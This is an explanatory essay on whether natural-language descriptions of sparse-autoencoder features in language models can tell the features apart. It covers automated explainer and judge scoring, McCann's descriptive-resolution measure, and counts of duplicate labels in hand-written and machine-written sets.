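# Whether natural-language descriptions of neural-network features can tell the features apart

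## How learned features get their descriptions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses to compute its own list. The last layer predicts the next token. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. One widely used method splits a layer's activity into thousands or millions of learned features, each active on some pieces of text and inactive on most. A second language model then reads text on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. Researchers then work largely with these descriptions, because nobody can inspect millions of features one at a time.

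A description can be true of its feature without identifying it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) published hand-written labels for features from two language models. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted 101 features among them with the label "plural nouns". A reader of that label can expect to find plural nouns where the feature is active, but can't tell whether it is active on every plural noun or only, say, on those in algebra textbooks. The reader also can't tell the feature apart from the other 100. Following a feature from the network to its label makes it easier to see how so many features can end up with the same one.

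### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the single positions in a layer's list of numbers, are poor candidates for description because one neuron can have several unrelated meanings. Researchers call this polysemanticity. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a very small language model and found a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Any short phrase that covers all four kinds of text will be too vague to be useful.

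The usual explanation is superposition. A network can make use of far more concepts than it has neurons, but any given passage involves only a few of them, so the network can represent each concept with its own combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation in which giving a neuron two meanings lowers the loss even without superposition. There are four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with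 two meanings.

### Encoding and decoding with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that looks for the combinations. Researchers train it on the activity of one layer of a finished model, and its job is to rebuild that activity from a few active features chosen out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the two steps in a form that most later work shares. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the layer's list of numbers at one token. The encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ is active:

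$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

The decoder then adds up the active features to produce an approximation of the original list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Here $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $a_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active. The more of this pattern $\mathbf{x}$ contains, the larger the product. If the product is 2.3 and $a_i$ is −1.5, the feature is active with strength 0.8. If the product is only 1.0, the sum is negative and the feature stays at zero. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction, the pattern that the feature contributes to the rebuilt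 activity. Researchers usually mean the decoder direction when they speak of "the direction" of a feature.

Training minimises the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The penalty keeps nearly all features at zero on any given token. This objective doesn't involve words or concepts, so a trained feature has an index number and two directions but no name until one is added from outside. People can observe which texts activate the feature and how the model's output changes when they switch it off or turn it up.

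The resulting features are much easier to interpret than neurons, though not perfectly interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had a co-author rate features and neurons without knowing which was which. The co-author looked at samples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron often seems to respond to a single concept when only its strongest examples are shown. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the co-author could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the co-author found anything above 8 quite interpretable.

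The rebuilt activity is also incomplete. The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, captured at least 65% of the variance in the layer while using fewer than 300 features per token on average. The rest is an error term, which has no features and so no descriptions. Open collections of SAEs now cover whole families of models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

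### From activations to a sentence

People can label a small number of features by hand, but not a dictionary of 34 million. Marks and colleagues labelled 67 features that contributed to a classifier of professional biographies. For each feature, they read the passages on which it was most active and looked at which tokens became more or less probable when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task, including features that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

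The automated alternative began in 2023 with Steven Bills and colleagues. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their version is a good one to follow in detail because it is cheap, its code is public, and later work has used it as a template.

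First they run the model and its SAE over about 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly. Even this much text contains few examples of some features. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features in a layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. In a dictionary of 16,000 features for the same model, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. So there is the least evidence for labelling the rarer and more specific features of a large dictionary.

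Next they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each in which the feature is active. Double angle brackets surround the active tokens, and a list after each excerpt gives their strengths. One worked example in the prompt brackets the phrase "over the moon", with strengths 5, 6 and 9 for its three words, and includes other excerpts containing "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The choice of excerpts affects the wording of the description.

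The explainer, here the language model Llama 3.1 70B, then receives the excerpts with instructions to describe concisely what they have in common. It should summarise patterns instead of listing important tokens, and it may ignore uninformative excerpts. The prompt's example answer for the idioms is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." For a real feature with excerpts such as "quickly circle back", "forced to retreat" and "will return to", the explainer described prepositions and verbs of directional movement that often indicate a return or reversal. The prompt contains excerpts for only one feature, so the explainer has no information about what activates the others. This stage costs about $200 per million features.

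Some features are hard to describe this way because the pattern lies in their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation but can't be described simply by the text that comes before those words. Most automated descriptions still concern a feature's inputs.

The procedure remains in use with newer models and small changes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the explainer, limits each description to 20 words, and brackets every token on which the feature exceeds a tenth of its maximum activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two explainers, which also test each other's descriptions. Each explainer receives up to ten of the strongest excerpts for a feature and five from each quarter of the activation range.

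### Three ways to score a description

The last step is to test the description, because a language model will produce one for almost any set of excerpts. A judge, also a language model, receives the description and some text that the explainer has not seen, and predicts where the feature is active. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activity. This test has three common versions.

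The simulation score, which comes from Bills and colleagues, demands the most from the judge, which has to predict a strength for every token in an excerpt. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists many more studies that use this measure than use the other two. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulation scoring costs at least five times as much as either alternative.

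For the detection score, the judge reads whole excerpts, five at a time, and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts in which each feature was active, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 in which it was not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. In one practice item in the judge's prompt, the description is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The judge should say yes to an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no to one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

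The fuzzing score applies the same yes-or-no question to individual tokens. In some excerpts, brackets mark the tokens on which the feature is active. In others, they mark different tokens, and the judge decides whether the brackets are in the right place. In the football example, brackets around "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches are wrong, even though the sentence is about football. EleutherAI, the research group behind the procedure, wrote in July 2024 that it made the incorrect versions by bracketing randomly chosen inactive tokens, as many as the average excerpt has active tokens.

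For the 131,000-feature Gemma dictionary, the median detection score was 0.74 and the median fuzzing score 0.76, against 0.51 on both for descriptions assigned at random, so the descriptions do carry information. The scores sometimes differ for the same feature, which helps show what each one measures. One feature, whose description began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and went on to mention formal tone, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, "is needed" was in brackets, and the judge could see that it fitted the description. In detection there were no brackets, so the judge had to decide which sentences contained such a verb, and a great many do. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the simulating judge had to work out which parts of the address mattered. For all three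 scores, the judge has a single description, and the score depends on the activity of a single feature.

### Three features and one true description

Suppose an SAE contains three features. F1 is active on plural nouns in mathematical prose, F2 on plural nouns in recipes, and F3 on plural nouns in any text. They would behave as follows on four short pieces of text.

| Text | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
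| "the roots of both polynomials" | active | inactive | active |
| "slice the onions thinly" | inactive | active | active |
| "the ministers left early" | inactive | inactive | active |
| "she left early" | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The explainer receives 40 excerpts for F1, with brackets around words like "roots", "integers" and "matrices", and outputs the description "plural nouns". It outputs the same description for F2, whose 40 excerpts have brackets around words like "onions" and "cloves", and for F3. All three descriptions are accurate, because every token that activates F1, F2 or F3 is a plural noun. Someone who has only the description can correctly predict that F1 is inactive on "she left early", but would wrongly expect it to be active on "onions".

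The phrase describes F3 about as well as any description could, but it is too broad for F1 and F2. EleutherAI illustrates this problem with a feature for the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "The word 'stop'" covers every case in which that feature is active, but also many in which it is not. "'Stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the cases after "won't". An explainer that wrote "plural nouns in mathematical prose" for F1 would have avoided too broad a description.

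Each of the three features has one fairly simple meaning, so polysemanticity does not explain the problem here. McCann describes this problem as the mirror image of polysemanticity, because many features share one description instead of one feature having many meanings. Sparse autoencoders were a response to polysemanticity, but a dictionary in which every feature had a single clean meaning could still contain many features with the same description.

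In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features that were active mainly on the word "the", each in a different context. A smaller dictionary had one for "the" in mathematical prose. The people who labelled the 101 "plural nouns" features sometimes noticed differences in context too, and wrote remarks such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts" in a comments field separate from the shared label.

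## What it means for two features to share a description

In the simplest case, two features share a description when their labels match character for character, as with the 101 features that Marks and colleagues labelled "plural nouns". A computer can find these matches without any judgement about meaning. Descriptions with different wording can also count as shared if they mean the same thing, lead a judge to the same predictions, or differ only in details that don't help a reader choose between the features. How many shared descriptions researchers find depends on which of these cases they count.

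### Four ways for descriptions to match

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines a public set of SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. More than 150 of these features have machine-written descriptions that mention coffee. Most of the descriptions differ slightly, but three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the exact same one, "references to coffee". These three respond differently to the same passage about coffee and change the model's output in different ways. The one in layer 29 activates on the token "coff", so it activates on both "coffee" and "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

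A search for identical strings misses paraphrases. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for these with an embedding model, which converts each description into a vector so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The paper takes the 10% of feature pairs whose decoder directions are least alike and measures the share with descriptions among the most similar 10% of all pairs. This share would be 10% if the similarity of descriptions were unrelated to the similarity of directions. For 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, did worse than chance, at 15.92%. The share was 6.66% with descriptions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.74% with those from an explainer that He and colleagues trained.

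One pair with very different directions had the default descriptions "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained explainer mentioned page styling for one and database migration code for the other. The rate is only a relative measure, because a tenth of the pairs always counts as the most similar, whether an explainer describes every feature vaguely or precisely.

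A language model can also rate how similar two descriptions are. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for more consistent SAE features, paired features from two separately trained SAEs and had GPT-4.1 rate the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with similar directions often had nearly identical descriptions. This is a good result because the two SAEs had probably learned the same feature, and matching descriptions are a problem only when the features differ.

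Two descriptions can also be equivalent for a particular judge, if the judge makes the same predictions from both. Whether it does depends on the texts in the test. On the four short texts used earlier to compare F1, F2 and F3, a judge with the description "plural nouns" should answer no to "she left early" and yes to the other three. A judge with the description "the word 'the'" should give the same answers, because only those three contain "the". The test would need another text, such as "the minister left early", to separate the two descriptions.

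Whether two features share a description also depends on the judge's abilities. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, studied how a program should word phrases that pick out objects. They note that there is no point in asking a person for the magenta plug if that person can't tell magenta from maroon.

Even when two descriptions lead to different predictions, a score may not reflect the difference. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests for this by taking a correct concept and adding positive labels to random inputs, which makes the concept too generic. A sound score should then fall. Most of the metrics failed either this test or the opposite one, which removes some of the correct labels.

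Two descriptions can also differ in ways that look informative but don't help a reader tell the features apart. Five features in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 have different descriptions that all involve coffee. For each description, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* lists ten terms that should strongly activate the feature, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for cafés and coffee culture. The researchers then measured how strongly all five features responded to each list and rescaled the results to make them comparable.

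| Description | Feature's total on its own terms | Highest total on those terms |
|---|---|---|
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | 0.48 | 3.38 (coffee-related experiences) |
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | 2.02 | 2.02 (same feature) |
| "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" | 0.86 | 1.81 (cafés and coffee culture) |
| "references to cafés and coffee culture" | 4.18 | 4.18 (same feature) |
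| "references to coffee and its cultural significance" | 1.09 | 4.16 (coffee and related terms) |

A reader who used the descriptions to guess which feature would respond most to each list would be right for two of the five lists, compared with an average of one for random guessing. The paper concludes that the descriptions are unfit for telling the features apart, which is a little strong, since the café description worked well and fifty terms make a small test. But the descriptions are clearly less informative than their wording suggests. Two features in layer 27 show the same problem more directly. One is described as being about coffee experiences and related cultural practices, the other as being about coffee and its cultural significance. Both are active on "arabica" and "roastery", but only the first is active on "espresso" and "latte", a difference that the descriptions give a reader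 no reason to expect.

Descriptions often omit how much a feature depends on context. The layer 18 feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" is active on "coffee" even in a string of nonsense words. The drinks feature is inactive on "coffee" by itself but active after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison".

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how a feature's activation depends on context without using descriptions. They compute how sensitive the activation is to a small change in each token up to and including the current one, convert these sensitivities into shares that sum to one, and take the entropy of the shares. The score is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens have equal influence. When one context-dependent and one token-driven feature were drawn at random, the context-dependent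 one scored higher 73–84% of the time. A score like this could separate two features that have the same description.

If two features have identical descriptions, the descriptions mean the same thing and a consistent judge will make the same predictions from them, so a reader can't use them to tell the features apart. But differently worded descriptions can also mean the same thing, or lead a judge to the same predictions even when their meanings differ. Counting identical strings therefore finds only the most obvious cases, but it takes little computation and requires no judge, and McCann's definitions rely on it.

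### Collision clusters and descriptive resolution

Write $E(f)$ for the description of feature $f$. McCann defines the collision cluster of $f$ as the set of all features with the same string, including $f$ itself:

$$C_E(f) = \{\, g : E(g) = E(f) \,\}$$

A feature whose description is unique has a cluster of size 1.

Descriptive resolution measures how far the descriptions narrow down the choice of feature on average. Suppose someone picks one of $N$ features at random and reads out only its description. Beforehand, a listener lacks $\log_2 N$ bits of information about which feature it is. With eight features that is 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. Afterwards, only the features in the cluster are still possible, and the listener lacks $\log_2 |C_E(f)|$ bits. The resolution is the difference, averaged over all features:

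$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f} \log_2 |C_E(f)|$$

$F$ is the randomly chosen feature and $A$ is its description. Their mutual information, $I(F;A)$, is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Take eight features with four descriptions between them:

| Description | Number of features | Bits still missing for each |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 4 | 2 |
| "verbs of motion" | 2 | 1 |
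| "names of months" | 1 | 0 |
| "web addresses" | 1 | 0 |

The average number of missing bits is (4 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0 + 0) / 8 = 1.25, so the resolution is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits. For comparison, the labels in McCann's sample of 722 features have a resolution of 6.65 bits out of a possible 9.50.

Average cluster size is a less reliable guide because it can be averaged over descriptions or over features. In the example, the average over descriptions is 2, but the average over features is 2.75 because half of the features are in the largest cluster. McCann's "mean cluster size" is the average over descriptions, which is lower than the average over features whenever clusters differ in size.

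The result also depends on which features are in the set. The three features described as "references to coffee" form a cluster if the set covers all of Llama 3.1. But each is in a different layer, so a reader who knows the layer can still identify the feature from its description.

If there are only $k$ different descriptions, the resolution can't exceed $\log_2 k$ bits. To see why, let $n_j$ be the number of features with description $j$. Grouping the features by description gives

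$$I(F;A) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j}{N}\log_2\frac{N}{n_j} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{n_j} = \log_2 k$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The two sides are equal only when all clusters are the same size. With four descriptions the limit is 2 bits. Four clusters of two features reach that limit, while clusters of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 1.75 bits. If an explainer produced a million different descriptions for a dictionary of 34 million features, readers would still need on average at least $\log_2 34$ bits (about 5.1) to identify a feature from its description.

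### Whether there are too few descriptions to go round

McCann argues that collisions occur because there are fewer short descriptions than features. If so, some features would have to share a description, however careful the explainer was.

Three words should be enough to give each feature its own label, even in a dictionary of 34 million features. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000³, or 10¹², ordered three-word strings, which is about 30,000 per feature. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10,000 is a usable phrase, there are still about three phrases per feature. This is even clearer in McCann's sample, which has only 722 features, so one word from the same vocabulary would be enough to label each feature differently. The annotators used about three words per label on average but produced only 235 different strings.

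The $\log_2 k$ limit is still correct, but $k$ has to be the number of strings that explainers actually use. McCann comes close to this position when writing of a "narrow descriptive register" of broad noun phrases and syntactic categories. This version of the argument is much more plausible. If explainers use only a small part of the available language, different instructions or evidence might lead them to write "algebra plurals" instead of "plural nouns", which takes no extra words, whereas only longer descriptions would help if there were too few short strings.

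Counting possible strings ignores the requirement that a description be true of its feature. "Tuesday violin harbour" is probably unused in every feature dictionary, but it doesn't describe a feature that is active on plural nouns. When two features are active on almost the same texts, there may be no short, true phrase that separates them. How often this happens depends on the features, so we can't find out by counting strings.

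### Identification without description

Naming the features "feature 1", "feature 2" and so on gives the maximum resolution, $\log_2 N$ bits, because every cluster then has size 1. But these names contain no information about which texts activate the features or what the features do.

This is possible because the formula depends only on the sizes of the clusters. Shuffling the descriptions among the features would leave the resolution unchanged, even though randomly assigned descriptions get detection scores no better than guessing. Trivial edits can also raise the resolution. In the example with eight features, adding a full stop to two of the four "plural nouns" labels splits that cluster in half and raises the resolution from 1.75 to 2.25 bits.

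Researchers met the same problem with decision trees, which sort cases by checking one attribute after another. A common method chose whichever attribute gave the most information about the correct category. Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) describes a medical problem in which this method chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, although specialists considered other attributes more relevant. Splitting one value of an attribute into two never reduces the information the attribute gives, so the method favours attributes with many values. In the extreme case, an attribute with random values that are almost all different gives the maximum information about the cases used to build the tree but is useless for classifying new ones.

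Quinlan's remedy of dividing the gain by the information in the attribute itself doesn't work for descriptive resolution. A decision tree predicts a category, and much of the information in a record number is irrelevant to that. Descriptive resolution is about which feature is being described, so every difference between two strings counts towards it. The information in the descriptions therefore equals the resolution, and the ratio is 1 for both ordinary labels and serial numbers. Only a separate check of whether a description correctly predicts the feature's behaviour can distinguish labels from serial numbers.

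Neural networks can also learn to identify things without describing them in human terms. In a referential game, one network sends a symbol for an image and another must pick out that image. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that the networks succeeded because their internal representations of the images had become closely aligned, although those representations did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in the images.

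According to Dale and Reiter, a phrase picks out an object if everything in the phrase is true of that object and something in it is false of every other candidate. If the candidates are a small black dog, a large white dog and a small black cat, "the black dog" identifies the first, but "the dog" doesn't because it is also true of the white dog.

They add that the hearer must know, or be able to see easily, that these conditions hold. Their example is a passenger who tells a stranger on a bus, "Get off one stop before I do." The instruction is accurate and picks out exactly one stop, but the stranger can't use it in time. Similarly, someone who has only texts to go by can't use a serial number to identify a feature.

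A description has to be true of its feature and identify it, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. For F1, the feature for plural nouns in mathematical prose, the description "plural nouns" is true but not unique. "Feature 1" is unique but describes nothing, and "verbs of motion" could be unique but false. "Plural nouns in mathematical prose" meets both requirements, because it is true of F1 and separates it from F2 and F3.

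A unique string doesn't always meet the second requirement, either. Suppose an explainer gives F1 and F2 their more specific descriptions and keeps "plural nouns" for F3, which is active on all plural nouns. All three strings differ, so the resolution is at its maximum. But if "plural nouns" means only that every activating token is a plural noun, it is also true of F1 and F2. It identifies F3 only if it means that the feature is active on all plural nouns and nothing else. Readers have little reason to assume this stricter meaning when the explainer has seen excerpts for one feature and no counterexamples.

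*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes collision in terms of whether one explanation "also fits unrelated features". That covers F1, F2 and F3 in this example, but McCann's formal definition does not, because it requires identical strings.

### Polysemanticity and competing descriptions

Collision and polysemanticity can affect the same features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both human concepts and the activity of a neuron as sets of inputs. In their illustration, three neurons are active on tigers, so they could all be described as "tiger", which is a collision. One of them is also active on cars, which makes it polysemantic.

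In this framework, whether a feature is polysemantic depends on human vocabulary. A feature that is active on both tigers and cars counts as polysemantic because English has no word for that set of inputs. Vocabulary can also cause collisions, as when F1 and F2 share the description "plural nouns" because English has a ready phrase for the whole set, although each is active on only part of it.

If a description picked out exactly the texts on which its feature was active, any two features with that description would be active on the same texts. So if two features share a description but are active on different texts, the description must be inexact for at least one of them. Even an exact description can fail to tell two features apart, because features that are active on the same texts can still differ in how strongly they activate or in their effect on the model's output.

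One feature can also have several descriptions, sometimes because it has several meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that groups the inputs that activate a feature, so that each group can have its own description. The method found a highly varied set of concepts for a neuron that earlier researchers had labelled "possibly monosemantic". A list of descriptions can identify a feature even if other features share each item on it. For example, two features might both have "plural nouns" on their lists, but only one might also have "names of months".

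Alternatively, the descriptions may be competing guesses about a single meaning. For one feature in Llama 3.1, GPT-5's description was about third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", while the one from He and colleagues' explainer was about film titles containing the word "Hates". A text written to match the verb description did not activate the feature, but one written to match the film description activated it at 12.44, about four times the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia.

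Different wordings of the same description also complicate the measurement of resolution. Suppose an explainer labels each of two features by choosing at random between "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural". Half the time the labels will differ, and the formula will give the full 1 bit. But each label is equally likely for either feature, so a reader who knew how the explainer worked would learn nothing from the labels about which feature is which. McCann's definition assumes one fixed description per feature, and with only one set of labels, researchers can't tell whether a difference in wording reflects a real difference between the features or just chance.

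## How often distinct features share a description

Marks and colleagues labelled the 722 features in McCann's sample by hand. The features come from Google's Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M, and 593 of them (82.1%) have the same label as at least one other. This rate probably doesn't carry over to features in general, because most of the 722 came from a study of how the models handle singular and plural. Machine-written descriptions seem to match exactly much less often. But the explainers that write them tend to word the same thing differently each time, so a low rate of exact matches is weak evidence that readers can tell the features apart.

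### Identical labels in the hand-written set

The table shows "plural nouns" and some other large clusters. A site is one component of one layer, such as the attention output of layer 3, and each site has its own SAE.

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 101 | 18 |
| "plural animate nouns" | 36 | 15 |
| "promotes singular verbs" | 25 | 6 |
| "plural inanimate nouns" | 19 | 9 |
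| "singular animate nouns" | 18 | 10 |
| "singular subjects" | 13 | 4 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

On average, the labels provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to having to choose among about seven equally likely features. The "plural nouns" cluster accounts for about a third of the missing bits.

McCann's mean cluster size of 3.07 is the average over labels, 722 divided by 235, and it is low because 129 of the labels belong to only one feature each. With $n_j$ again standing for the number of features with label $j$, the average over features is

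$$\frac{1}{722}\sum_j n_j^2$$

The fifteen largest clusters, whose sizes McCann lists, bring the sum to 20.2. The smaller clusters raise it to about 22, so a feature shares its label with about 21 others on average. This average also depends heavily on one label, "plural nouns", which contributes 14 of the 22. Still, half of the features have one of the twenty most common labels.

Two other published figures need a correction or a caveat. McCann writes that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but according to the note on McCann's own table, 18 is the number of sites. The second figure is the total number of features. McCann starts from 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features and removes one duplicate, which should leave 746, but the reported total is 24 lower and the paper doesn't explain why. This hardly affects the main result, because whatever labels the 24 features had, including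 them would put the share of features with a repeated label between 79% and 86%.

A reader usually knows which site a feature comes from, and this helps with some collisions more than others. The 101 "plural nouns" features average between five and six per site, so knowing the site rules out most of them but still leaves several candidates. Knowing the site doesn't help with "she", because all ten features with that label are at the same site. McCann correctly points out that 60 of the 106 repeated labels appear in at least two layers, and that features in different layers can't be the same feature. But these are also the cases where knowing the layer helps the reader most, and collisions within a single dictionary are harder to resolve.

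McCann's count leaves out the annotators' separate notes. Of the 70 features with a note, 39 have a hedge in it, such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except", so the annotators often knew that the label was too simple. But most of the 593 features with a repeated label have no note, so even perfectly informative notes would not be enough to distinguish them all.

### How Marks and colleagues chose the features

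Marks and colleagues were looking for circuits, meaning sets of features that together produce a particular behaviour. Their main example was subject–verb agreement. After "The teacher", a model should find "is" more probable than "are", and after "The teachers" it should be the other way round. Let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". To measure how much a feature $f$ matters, they ask how $m$ would change if the model read one phrase, $x$, while the feature had the activation it has on the other phrase, $x'$:

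$$\mathrm{IE}(f) = m\big(x \mid f = f(x')\big) - m(x)$$

IE stands for indirect effect. Computing it exactly for every feature would take too long, so the researchers used a linear approximation, averaged the results over many pairs of sentences, and kept the features whose average effect, positive or negative, was larger than a threshold. If a feature is equally active on "The teacher" and "The teachers", swapping one activation for the other changes nothing, so its effect is zero. The method therefore selects features that respond differently to singular and plural subjects, so it is unsurprising that so many of them have labels about plural nouns.

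Marks and colleagues repeated this for four kinds of sentence, including some with a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The circuits shared many features. In both models, more than 85% of the features in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" were also in the circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". They also set the thresholds by hand to limit how many features they had to label.

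The labels reflect this selection. Of the fifteen most common labels, thirteen contain the word "singular" or "plural", and those thirteen cover 307 features, or 43% of the set. The other two are "she" and "he". The features with those two labels probably come from the circuits behind the classifier of professional biographies, which contained many features for gendered pronouns and names.

McCann found that the labels supply 61.8% of the information needed to identify a Gemma feature and 80.9% for a Pythia feature. For the 470 Gemma features, about 3.4 bits are missing, which leaves a choice among roughly ten features. For the 277 Pythia features, about 1.5 bits are missing, which leaves roughly three. McCann attributes the difference between the models to the larger number of Gemma features labelled "in the same conceptual region".

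The choice of circuits supports this explanation. In their code repository, Marks and colleagues describe the labels as mainly for plotting circuits, so nearly all the labelled features probably belong to one. The only Gemma circuit unrelated to agreement was for the biography classifier, and it had 46 features. If the labels cover only circuit features, at least 424 of the 470 Gemma features, or 90%, come from the agreement circuits. The Pythia features are more varied. They include 67 from the biography classifier and others from two behaviours that an automatic search found: continuing sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2", and predicting "to" after phrases such as "They asked us".

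Marks and colleagues labelled each feature in their example circuit so that they could group the features by function, such as those that detect the number of a noun and those that promote a particular verb form. Giving features with the same role the same label is convenient for this. They were not trying to give each feature its own name, though McCann treats the repeated labels as a sign that even careful experts fail to identify features.

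Other people might have labelled the same features differently. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from an online community of machine learning researchers to describe Pythia features. The volunteers often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. They also rated the features' interpretability from 0 to 100. Features chosen at random averaged 52.8, those with the largest effects on agreement averaged 62.3, and those with the largest effects on the biography classifier averaged 81.5. So the features in McCann's count are probably easier to interpret than most, as well as more alike in subject.

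The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues used contain about 1.9 million features, and 722 is less than one in 2,000 of them. A random sample of 722 would include far fewer features for plural nouns, but it would also miss most of the collisions in the full dictionaries, because two features with the same label would rarely both be drawn. The 82.1% therefore doesn't estimate the figure for a whole dictionary, and it isn't clear whether the true figure is higher or lower.

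### Exact matches among machine-written descriptions

McCann expects collisions to be at least as common in machine-written descriptions, and probably more common. Automated explainers are given fewer examples than the human experts were, tend to use broad noun phrases, and often have to produce descriptions that score well with a judge, which a description can do without being unique. McCann did not test this and calls a count of the descriptions on Neuronpedia, or of those for Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, the obvious next step. McCann also slightly overstates the contrast with the human experts, crediting them with having seen each feature's full pattern of activity. For the biography classifier at least, Marks and colleagues worked from the examples that activated each feature most strongly and from its effects on the output. Automated explainers often receive the same kind of evidence.

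A count from a small sample doesn't fit McCann's expectation. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B rate news summaries. They found 140 features, from a dictionary of 16,384, that were active disproportionately often on summaries that experts had rated well or on summaries that experts had rated badly. Neuronpedia had descriptions for 113 of these features. There were 111 different descriptions, and only "numbers and currency" and "three" appeared twice. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, wrote all the descriptions.

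Only four of the 113 features, or 3.5%, have a repeated description, against 82.1% in the hand-written set. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a feature in a larger sample is more likely to share its description with another. A fairer measure is the chance that two features drawn at random from the same sample have the same description. That chance is about 2.9% in the hand-written set. The 113 features make 6,328 pairs, of which two match, so their chance is 0.03%, or about ninety times lower.

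Almost all of Gemini's descriptions are different, even though they include labels such as "python code", "html structure" and "three", which are no longer than the human annotators' average of three words. This suggests that short labels don't inevitably repeat. Repetition seems to depend more on how varied the features are than on how long the labels are.

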